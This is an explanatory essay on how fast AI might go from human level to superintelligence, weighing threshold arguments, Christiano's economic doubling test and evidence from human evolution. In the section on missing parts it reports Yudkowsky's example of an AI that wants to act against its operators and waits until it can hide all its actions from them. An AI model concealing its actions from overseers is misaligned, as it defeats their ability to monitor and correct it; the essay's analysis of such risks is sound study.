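# Intelligence thresholds, the human level and the speed of AI takeoff

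## What a threshold in intelligence would be, and what takeoff speed means

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or from a modest effect on the economy, to far beyond it. Estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries. A government with ten years between the first AI that can do most office work and the first that outperforms whole research institutes would have time to watch, legislate and correct its mistakes, but with only a week it could do very little. People who expect a short takeoff have several reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. One is the belief that intelligence has a threshold near the human level, so that a machine just below it is a useful tool while one just above it can shape world events.

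Suppose AI systems improve by the same amount every year on some fair measure of ability, both before and after they reach the human level. Their effects on the world (what they earn, invent, build or take control of) might also grow steadily. Or the effects might jump in one year near the human level, even though ability grew by only the usual amount. The dispute about a threshold is over whether to expect such a jump.

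A continuous scale of intelligence does not settle whether there are thresholds on it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, treats intelligence as a continuum. It draws on the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. On that scale the human level is one point among others. But temperature is also continuous, and ice still melts at a particular temperature. Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AI will bring a single transformative step, and find a series of such changes more plausible, because progress may keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration is compatible with thresholds along the way.

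### Natural, competition and scoring thresholds

A *natural threshold* is a level of intelligence at which a small gain in ability brings a disproportionate gain in power, regardless of who else is around. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review of arguments by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of boats. Boats can improve a little every year without being able to reach the next island, until one year a boat gets there. The distance to the island does not depend on who else is sailing. The corresponding claim about intelligence would be that some mental ability, perhaps the ability to reason about any subject, starts to work at a certain level and makes science, engineering and strategy possible together.

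A *competition threshold* matters only because it is where AI overtakes the humans it competes with. Suppose two builders bid for a contract and the lower bid wins. A builder who cuts his price from one per cent above his rival's to one per cent below it goes from no work to all of it. The price at which this happens depends only on the rival's bid. "There need not be any threshold in nature", AI Impacts wrote in setting out this argument. In a world that humans dominate, a move from slightly worse than them to slightly better could be "a step change in value generated". AI Impacts itself thought the argument weak, partly because people differ so much in skill that "human" is not one level to overtake.

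A *scoring threshold* is an apparent jump that comes from how someone measures ability. If a pupil scores 49 in March and 51 in April, and the pass mark is 50, the school records a failure and then a pass, although the pupil has learnt only a little. A line labelled "human level" on a chart of AI test results can likewise make a small improvement look like a jump. But scoring thresholds can also cause real jumps, because people act on them. If a regulator admits driverless cars to the roads at a fixed safety score, the number of driverless cars really does leap when a manufacturer reaches that score, though the regulator could have set a different one.

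A natural threshold is easy to confuse with a competition threshold, since both might lie near the human level and an observer would see only one leap. The difference is that if people were all much more capable than they are now, a competition threshold would be higher too, while a natural threshold would stay where it is.

### How to time a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how much time passes between the arrival of human-level machine intelligence and that of radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises his three cases. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

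Both ends of this interval need a definition, and the available definitions differ a good deal. In the DeepMind definition, from Genewein and colleagues, artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of these tasks, because present models are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers use a stricter notion, *high-level machine intelligence*, which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could satisfy the DeepMind definition years before it satisfied the survey's.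 In ordinary use, "human level" is closest to the DeepMind sense, the ability of a typical person across most mental work, although that level shifts as people acquire better tools.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence, the far end of takeoff, as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would need perhaps a tenth of the time. That standard is very far above the median person, and the distance is longer still if a forecaster starts from a weaker system. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, observes that the people with the shortest forecasts for AGI tend to have a mild version of it in mind, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last.

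Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that needs neither definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff, by this test, therefore involves several years of growth without modern precedent before output first doubles in a single year.

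The general form of his test is whether the economy has ever doubled in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied it to estimates of world output since prehistory and found two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. A doubling of this kind probably also happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are thin. The industrial revolution was not one of the cases, so it was a slow takeoff by this standard.

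A "slow" takeoff can still be over quickly. Suppose world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each later doubling also taking half as long as the one before. This passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling starts. The doubling times add up to eight years (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8), so in theory output becomes infinite eight years after the start. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Real systems run into limits long before output becomes infinite, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but a lot can happen first. Cotra similarly describes the "slow" view as one in which the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

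The choice of starting point can change a forecast of takeoff speed even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson measures from AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could perform all of them. He puts the chance that this takes less than three years at roughly 50 per cent, and the chance that it takes less than ten at 80 per cent. When he measures from 20 to 100 per cent of the tasks in AI research instead, the chances drop to 30 per cent for three years and 70 per cent for ten. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so research automation is already well advanced when AI reaches 20 per cent of tasks in the economy. Some disagreement about takeoff comes from using different starting points, but Sarma and colleagues find that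 a substantial part of the disagreement about AGI forecasts remains when people share both definitions and data.

### Why fast and discontinuous are different properties

A *discontinuity* is an advance well above the past trend of some metric, and AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. If a metric that has grown 2 per cent a year doubles overnight, the discontinuity is about 35 years, because doubling at the old rate would take log 2 ÷ log 1.02 years. In a smaller, real case, the rating of the best chess programs rose in 2007 by a little more than five years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

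This measure depends on how fast the metric was already growing. If a metric grows 50 per cent a year, an overnight doubling is a jump of 1.7 years' progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the computing power available to AI after allowing for better chips, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a doubling is less than four months' progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a ten-billion-fold jump. For the metric that grows 2 per cent a year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a jump of 22 per cent.

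So a trend can be very fast without containing a discontinuity, like the hyperbolic curve above. A slow trend can also contain a large one, as when a metric gains 22 per cent in a night and then resumes its usual 2 per cent. Identifying a discontinuity takes some judgement, because the analyst has to decide how to extend the old trend, and an accelerating curve will seem to break away from an extension that assumes a constant rate. AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

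### One history, two graphs

The same takeoff can be slow when measured by AI's abilities but fast when measured by its economic effects. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises this as an objection to Christiano's test. AI could improve gradually for years while it remains a tiny part of the economy, so economic output would hardly respond until AI is close to transformative.

A reply in the online discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when this happens in a simple model. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Four years before that year begins, AI output is 1/81 of human output. Over those four years, growth in AI output alone almost doubles total output,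 and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff just barely counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold a year in the same model, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years AI has added no more than that eighth to the total, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. Yet AI output grew by the same factor every year, and the model contains no threshold. A sudden change in the economic statistics would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, that AI had crossed a special level of intelligence.

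Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of abrupt takeoff, argues more forcefully for a gap between ability and effects in a published exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expects world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI ends the world. He grants that some step in any process is continuous on some level, but points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, the almost-critical pile was of little use as a source of power. This example shows that smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth effects, but it does not show whether intelligence behaves like a chain reaction.

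A technology's performance can also jump while its value for money changes little. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun but pay a much higher price for it. AI Impacts says it does not know how well history supports this reasoning. Nuclear weapons are one supporting case, since they were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

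### Which combinations would make takeoff fast

The speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly ability rises and how much power each gain in ability brings. Natural and competition thresholds both concern the second factor. A natural threshold could make AI's effects jump even if AI research kept its present pace, provided that AI could use its new abilities without waiting years for factories, permits or customers. If the threshold lies between apes and humans, however, humans have already passed it, and an AI that crosses it would only join them. To far surpass humans, the AI would need to cross a higher threshold or have some other advantage, such as speed or ease of copying.

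With only a competition threshold, the size of the leap depends on how many people AI overtakes at about the same time. If it passes clerks in one year and surgeons twenty years later, the gains add up gradually. The gain from overtaking a given group of workers also comes only once. Such a threshold could produce a burst of output, and so a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if the transition to superintelligence, which Bostrom measures, took decades.

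If AI systems speed up the research that improves AI, this feedback may make ability rise so steeply that takeoff is fast even when power increases smoothly with ability. If there is also a natural threshold, feedback would shorten the time that AI spends just below it, when people might still notice what was coming. A scoring threshold doesn't speed up events unless somebody has tied a decision to the score.

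Anyone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has to reject the natural threshold and also believe that AI will overtake people gradually, that feedback in AI research will be weak or late, and that AI's share of the economy will grow slowly enough for a four-year doubling to come first.

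## Theoretical arguments for and against a natural threshold

The best-known evidence for a natural threshold is the large gap between chimpanzees and humans, but some arguments for one don't rely on biology. They start from what computation allows, or from how the parts of a mind fit together, and try to show that one small step in building an AI must produce a large gain in power.

### Universality

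A pocket calculator can do only the operations that its makers built in. A computer with a handful of basic instructions (read a number, change it, store it, use the result to choose the next instruction) can run any program at all, if it has enough memory and time. The line between the two machines is sharp, and a single extra instruction can take a machine across it. The argument from universality puts a similar line between minds:

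1. Below a certain level, a mind has a fixed stock of skills and can learn only things close to them.
2. Above that level, a mind can learn any cognitive skill, given enough time and memory.
3. A mind that can learn any cognitive skill is far more powerful than one that cannot.
4. Therefore a small gain in ability at that level brings a very large gain in power.

The first two premises may well be true. People learn calculus and fly aircraft, although nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them for either. The third premise is the problem, because "can learn" there means only "could learn eventually". A 1940s relay computer with enough tape for memory could run a modern weather model, but at about one operation a second it would need billions of years to produce a one-day forecast.

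Chess is a similar case. A short program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end, but as Genewein and colleagues note, there are too many lines for even very advanced computers. Strong chess programs look at a tiny fraction of them and rely on choosing well which ones to ignore.

Genewein and colleagues also describe the extreme case, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent called AIXI. It treats every computable world as a possible environment, gives simpler worlds more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as it observes more. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. By construction, no agent gets a higher Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. The brute-force approximations are about as universal as a program can be, but their universality gives them almost no power in practice,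 because the computing power they need grows very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence.

Universality also does not guarantee reliability. A mind that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a mind complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. This holds whether the error rate is high or low, so no level of reliability stands out as a threshold. However, if a mind could find and repair its own mistakes as fast as it made them, its errors would stop accumulating and the length of task it could manage would rise steeply. That would be a natural threshold, but a universal mind could still be too error-prone to reach it.

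Christiano adds that if universality is valuable, developers will build it early, even if the system is slow or expensive, so the first universal AI should be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doubts that it settles much. The first universal AI might already have abilities that early primates lacked when they began to think deeply, such as precise arithmetic or programming skill, and its owners could soon give it a hundred times the computing power. His reply is sound, but it makes a fast takeoff depend on the other abilities an AI happens to have when it becomes universal, rather than on universality itself.

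### One algorithm

A different argument concerns the number of ideas that intelligence needs:

1. General intelligence rests on very few insights, perhaps only one.
2. A system that lacks any of these insights has little general ability.
3. Researchers find the insights one at a time.
4. Therefore the last insight takes AI from little general ability to a great deal.

AI Impacts collected some reasons for thinking that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play the board game Go may be most of those needed for much intellectual work. And deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simulated neurons on data, may already be the algorithm for intelligence, lacking only hardware and adjustment. But if researchers already have the algorithm, discovering it will not cause a future leap, and AI will improve with hardware, which usually improves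 steadily.

AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, while large discontinuities are rare. Anyone who expects a leap from a simple idea would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause leaps, a pattern that past searches have not found.

A more specific objection is that AIXI, a complete and compact definition of general intelligence, is about two decades old and has contributed little to modern AI. Genewein and colleagues compare it with thermodynamics, from which an engineer could not work out how to build a modern combustion engine. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, has improved about threefold a year over the past decade, mostly through many small changes. If twenty improvements each triple efficiency, none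 of them is a larger proportional jump than the others.

The last insight can do much more than that only if the earlier ones are nearly worthless without it. Present AI systems make this hard to believe. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough for AGI, yet people already use systems built with them to write software and prove theorems.

Still, a single better method can greatly reduce the work needed to solve a particular problem. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 20 million, which is 25,000 times fewer. No method that works by comparing names can do much better than merge sort, so a second saving of that size isn't possible with such methods.

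Compression theory has a sharper example. A program just long enough to compute pi will produce as many correct digits as anyone wants, but one too short to hold the rule can produce only a few, as the fraction 22/7 does. Going from a few correct digits to unlimited digits may take very little extra code. Genewein and colleagues point out that no general method can predict how good the imperfect solutions to a problem will be without running the candidate programs.

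Theory therefore can't rule out sudden gains on particular problems. Genewein and colleagues expect the Legg-Hutter score of ideal algorithms to rise smoothly with computing power, but this isn't evidence against such gains, because the score is an average over tasks and can rise smoothly even if ability on each task arrives all at once. An insight like merge sort, however, helps only with sorting. General intelligence covers a great many tasks, so it would leap as a whole only if one insight unlocked most of them together.

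Bostrom's version of the argument adds hardware progress. If researchers take a long time to find one key insight while computers keep improving, its discovery could take AI from below the human level to far above it. AI Impacts reviews a related argument that searching for an AI design takes much more computation than training the AI, and training takes much more than running it, so whoever finds a design will have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies.

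AI Impacts replies that cheap copying is normal for software and rarely causes a leap. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying may enlarge a leap that something else has caused, but it is hard to see how it could start one. And if adding hardware were an easy way to make large gains, developers would already have done it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so developers have hardly been waiting for new ideas before using more hardware.

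### The missing part

The argument from a missing part does not need intelligence to be simple. It needs only that the parts of a mind depend on one another:

1. General ability needs several parts, and the weakest one caps the whole.
2. As AI approaches the human level, most of its parts are already much better than the whole can make use of.
3. Developers repair the weakest part quickly.
4. Therefore the ability of the whole leaps.

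Suppose nine of an AI's ten parts (memory, vision, arithmetic and so on) score 100, while the tenth, perhaps long-range planning, scores 10. If the weakest part caps overall performance, the AI performs at 10. Raising the tenth part to 100 then lifts overall performance from 10 to 100. The average of the ten scores rises only from 91 to 100, so anyone tracking that average would be surprised by the jump in performance.

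The gain from improving an AI's weakest part depends on how strictly that part limits overall performance. Suppose nine of ten parts score 100 and the tenth improves from 10 to 100. If the parts are equal stages of a job, and the scores are the speeds at which the AI does them, its overall speed rises from 53 to 100, slightly less than double. If the parts can fully substitute for one another, overall performance is the average of the scores and rises by about a tenth. Performance rises tenfold only if the weakest part sets a nearly strict cap on the whole.

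The second premise is already partly true. Computers passed human levels of memory and arithmetic speed long ago, because people wanted these abilities for other purposes. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. A car must be safe enough in every respect before it may replace a human driver, and by then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common.

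The third premise is the weak one. A cap explains why the AI's overall ability is limited by its weakest part, but gives no reason to expect that part to improve fast. If the tenth part improves by 5 points a year, the AI's ability rises at the same steady rate and takes 18 years to go from 10 to 100.

Bostrom's two-subsystem argument has the same gap. He imagines an AI with one subsystem of specialised techniques and another for general reasoning. The AI uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised techniques score 50 every year, while the general reasoning score doubles annually from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and 128. An observer who sees only the better score will record 50, 50, 50, 64 and 128, so the AI will seem stuck for years and then take off.

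This is a good explanation of how people might be caught off guard. But after the crossing, the AI improves only as fast as its general reasoning does, and the example assumes that this was fast from the start. If general reasoning gained 2 points a year instead, the AI would gain 2 points a year after the crossing. The argument therefore assumes the rapid progress it is supposed to explain. The crossing point also depends on how good the specialised techniques are, so it is not a natural threshold. It is more like a competition threshold, with older software in place of the human rival.

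### The slightly worse version

People who expect gradual progress give all these arguments the same general answer. They say that before anyone builds a remarkable machine, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the dispute between the two, summarizes the point as "slightly less cool versions of cool things are still pretty cool". On this view, the slightly worse machine is easier to build, so it comes first and provides most of the gain.

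In the example with ten parts, developers have a strong reason not to let the tenth part lag. A point of progress on it raises the whole by a point, while a point on any other part adds nothing, so developers who know this will work on it until it catches up. Genewein and colleagues say current models are weakest at learning continually after training, handling very long tasks and planning robustly, and report that large numbers of researchers are working on these problems.

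People can also stand in for the missing part. If an AI that plans poorly works with a human planner who would score 60, the pair performs at 60. Repairing the AI's planning then raises performance from 60 to 100, rather than from 10 to 100 as it would have without the planner. AI Impacts observes that self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation, because human drivers already navigate by computer.

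This is a strong reply for most products, but it fails when:

- **Nobody knows how to improve the lagging part.** Money and effort then produce no steady gain, and the repair comes whenever the idea does. Genewein and colleagues consider changes of this kind, such as a completely new way of training, nearly impossible to predict.
- **People can't supply what is missing.** A computer that reacts very fast but steers badly cannot lend its speed to a human driver, as AI Impacts concedes. The same goes for a task that needs a million decisions an hour. The human planner in the example might raise the quality of the AI's work to 60, but the pair would plan at human speed.
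- **A partial version is worth little.** Half a word processor is no use for writing letters. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide 95 per cent of what it does, it will do nothing suspicious, for fear of being caught, but if it can hide everything, it will act. Its behaviour changes abruptly after a small gain in skill.

Yudkowsky's example is persuasive about abruptness but not about a natural threshold, because the level of skill the AI needs depends on how closely its operators watch it. His business examples have a similar weakness. He knows of no earlier company that had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much. But shoppers and sellers gather where other shoppers and sellers already are, so a company slightly behind may lose nearly everything to the leader. This effect comes from competition and would exist at any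 level of technology.

Another problem for the gradualist view is that the first machine of a new kind has no slightly worse predecessor. AI Impacts calls this "starting high". The first aeroplane flew slowly and not far, but its wings were already 40 feet across, and no one had worked up to that size from flying machines the size of a bird. Perhaps the first AGI will also be impressive from the start in some respect that nobody could measure before.

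AI Impacts answers that a new trait which mattered to the economy would also show up in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and discontinuities in such measures are rare. Wingspan could start high because hardly anyone cared about it. AI Impacts admits that it had not searched specifically for important technologies that started high, so its answer is plausible but has not been tested much. It also points out that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than humans, then humans are an example of a lesser general intelligence, so a mind can evidently be general without being overwhelmingly capable.

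### Is the human level a natural stopping place?

A threshold near the human level would make AI's power increase sharply there, whereas a ceiling there would rule out a takeoff. Humans did not quickly become far more intelligent after reaching their present level, which might suggest a ceiling. AI Impacts notes, however, that the usual explanation is that brains ran into hardware limits.

The limits on brains are largely biological. The table compares them with the physical limits on machines, most of which come from a list by Genewein and colleagues.

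| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second along a nerve fibre | The speed of light, about 300 million metres a second |
| Speed of computation | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | Bremermann's limit, the maximum speed of computation in a given mass |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Landauer's principle, a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit |
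| Storage | Whatever fits in a skull that can pass through the birth canal | The Bekenstein bound, the most information that a given space and energy can hold |

The gaps between the two columns are very large. Light travels 300 kilometres in the roughly one thousandth of a second that a fast nerve signal takes to cross a head. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By rough estimates, the brain's synapses pass 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. A synaptic signal is not equivalent to erasing a bit, but the gap is several million-fold, so it would remain large even if the comparison were off by a factor of a thousand. Machines also have advantages that do not depend on physical limits. For example, an AI can copy its whole memory to another computer, while a person needs years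 to teach another person a profession.

Other limits apply to brains and machines alike. Some mathematical questions have no answer that any program could find, and some problems need more computation than anyone will ever have. Experiments also take time, since even a very intelligent scientist has to wait for a cell culture to grow. A superintelligence would therefore not be all-powerful, and slow experiments could slow a takeoff considerably. But none of these limits lies at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will stop at or near that level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They expect the ceiling to depend on how long effective compute can keep growing and how quickly the returns from it diminish.

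A more serious reason to expect a stall near the human level is that AI learns so much from human work. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis called the *abstraction barrier*, proposed by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts, so they may be able to recombine those concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They find it highly improbable that this model would arrive at general relativity, since it would have no calculus and no idea of universal gravitation.

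Nobody has run that experiment at full scale, but recent results in mathematics count somewhat against a barrier. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many in a formal language that lets software check each step. This work goes beyond what people had proved, though it may use only concepts that people had already invented. If the barrier is real, it limits what a single AI can think of, but millions of fast copies could still outperform any human organisation on problems that existing concepts can solve.

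AI also depends on people to judge its work. To improve by training, a system needs a signal of which attempts were better, and human judges become less useful as its work surpasses theirs. This matters little where the judging is automatic. DeepMind's AlphaZero went far beyond human play in chess and Go by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won. Legal strategies and theories of history have no such rules. AI could therefore pass the human level in mathematics without slowing down, yet stay near it for years in fields where only people can tell good work from bad.

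## What human evolution shows

Theory allows for a natural intelligence threshold but doesn't show that one exists, so people who expect a fast takeoff often cite human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains share the same basic layout, and the human brain is only three to four times larger. The two lineages separated around seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon, while the survival of chimpanzees depends mostly on humans leaving them enough forest. If such a modest change in the brain made such a large difference, a modest change to an AI might do the same.

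### How alike the brains are

The biological premises are mostly correct. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams, according to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Humans have around 86 billion neurons, and *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) gives an estimate of 28 billion for chimpanzees. The human brain has nearly four times the mass of a chimpanzee's but only about three times the neurons.

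The human brain is also an ordinary primate brain in its composition. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts them. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. Elephants have heavier brains than humans and about 251 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer where much of thinking takes place. The human cortex has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although counts by different teams vary a good deal.

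The prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and is used for planning, is a possible exception to the similarity. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old measurement in which this region makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But when Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016) counted neurons for *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, they found that the region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Franchini and Pollard note that chimpanzees even have the main brain areas that control language in humans, though some of the long-range connections differ.

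The human brain also grew gradually. The oldest proposed member of the human lineage lived about seven million years ago and had a brain of 360 to 370 cubic centimetres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Modern chimpanzees average 405. Most of the growth came in the past three million years, when brain volume rose from about 450 to at least 1,350 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. A tripling over that period averages less than 0.4 per cent growth every ten thousand years.

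Some of this growth may have needed very little genetic change. Franchini and Pollard describe an experiment by Boyd and colleagues on a short stretch of DNA that regulates a gene active in the embryonic brain. The human version has ten mutations that chimpanzees lack. Mice given the human version developed a larger cortex before birth than mice given the chimpanzee version. Franchini and Pollard warn that the two groups of mice may have carried different numbers of copies of the DNA, and that nobody knew whether the gene is actually more active in human brains than in chimpanzee brains.

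Brain size alone, however, does not explain the leap well. A chimpanzee has more than four times as many neurons as a macaque, which has about 6.4 billion according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. That is a larger proportional increase than the one from chimpanzees to humans, but it did not give chimpanzees dominion over macaques. Anyone who draws conclusions about AI from ape and human evolution therefore has to explain what was special about the step from chimpanzees to humans.

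### Selection for something else

Christiano answers in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee slightly better at technology or science would hardly have had more offspring, so these abilities could stay near zero for millions of years while selection improved other things. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to lead to more offspring, they could improve quickly.

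Suppose a breeder selects horses only for speed, and one very fast stallion happens to be grey. In a few generations the stable may go from mostly brown to mostly grey, while speed improves by only a few per cent. The jump in colour doesn't show whether speed improves in jumps. Christiano thinks humanity's power is like the horses' colour, because evolution was not mainly selecting for it. But AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly.

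He adds that the more plausible Christiano's alternative explanation was beforehand, the less the human leap counts as evidence for a natural threshold. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief in a threshold, which is odds of one to four, and assumes that a threshold would make the leap certain. Without a threshold, evolution's changing targets might still have produced a leap. If the chance of that was 50 per cent, observing the leap doubles the odds of a threshold to one to two, or 33 per cent. If the chance was only 5 per cent, the odds rise twentyfold to five to one, or 83 per cent.

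Yudkowsky objects that theories which explain away the few awkward facts are often improbable to begin with. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a leap is without a threshold, which no one knows how to measure. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### One change, many subjects

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at general ability, but he thinks the human case is still informative. None of our ancestors had more children because of a talent for nuclear physics, chemistry or metallurgy, yet selection for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could learn all three. Natural selection doesn't add very many genes in a few million years, so a fairly small change to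 an ape must be able to open up many subjects at once. He concludes that in some parts of the space of possible minds, a small change produces a large gain in capability.

Christiano's reply is good, and it can explain why the leap came so late. But a shift in what evolution rewarded does not by itself explain why the same change let humans make both handaxes and nuclear reactors.

Yudkowsky's reply, though, shows only that a lump exists close to an ape. An ape already has sharp vision, memory, bodily skill and a sense of its companions' moods, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to develop. AI developers start somewhere else. They use gradient descent, which adjusts the strengths of a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors, and Yudkowsky accepts that this method has opened a different route. He described GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as less deeply general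 than a chimpanzee but better at a wide range of problems that people can pose as text. No animal ever had such broad but shallow ability. He also allows that some technologies might gradually become more general, and that gradient descent leans somewhat in that direction. But he claims that deeper designs remain possible and that somebody may find one before the shallow systems have transformed the economy.

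Christiano predicted that coding assistants would be poor at first, then slightly better, and would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. AI has since spread through software work, which fits his forecast. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also expected useful but limited systems to come first. He denied only that these systems would make the later steps gradual.

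### Would developers make evolution's mistake?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply by asking two questions. The first was whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge and skills that animals learn from one another. He put the probability of this at 50 per cent. The second was whether AI developers will keep pursuing all the simple and powerful changes to their systems, which he considered 30 per cent likely.

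A yes to the question about chimpanzees would both support and weaken Christiano's reply. If a simple change to an ape would have brought a leap, then evolution overlooked something, as he holds, but a simple change to a neural network might bring a leap too. So multiplying the probabilities above, which gives 15 per cent, doesn't give the chance that his reply is right.

Ngo's explanations for the lack of culture in other animals are more useful than his percentages. He gives 40 per cent to the possibility that a little culture is of little use until an animal's other skills are good enough. In that case, AI might improve suddenly even though developers are trying to make it useful. He gives 45 per cent to a failure of selection. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies, so a talent for language may bring an individual little benefit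 even where the whole group would gain. This possibility best fits Christiano's view. He gives the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and depend on a long history of selection for other skills. An AI that already had those other skills might then gain the missing ones quickly.

Ngo doubts that developers will do much better than evolution did. He notes that researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of such networks. He also asks whether anyone who had never seen a cultural animal would have predicted that culture would bring chimpanzees enormous benefits.

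Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo had misplaced the contrast between evolution and AI developers. On his reading, Christiano's point was that the two select for different things, not that developers are cleverer. Shah compares a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, in order to understand relativity, and learns it very fast. The student's knowledge of algebra would leap suddenly because the student had been trying to learn physics, not because of an oversight. Shah thinks that even developers with no more foresight than evolution would get gradual progress if they kept choosing whichever AI was more useful.

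Shah and Ngo also disagree about a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects much steadier progress than in human history, at least if the breeders reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting another abrupt rise.

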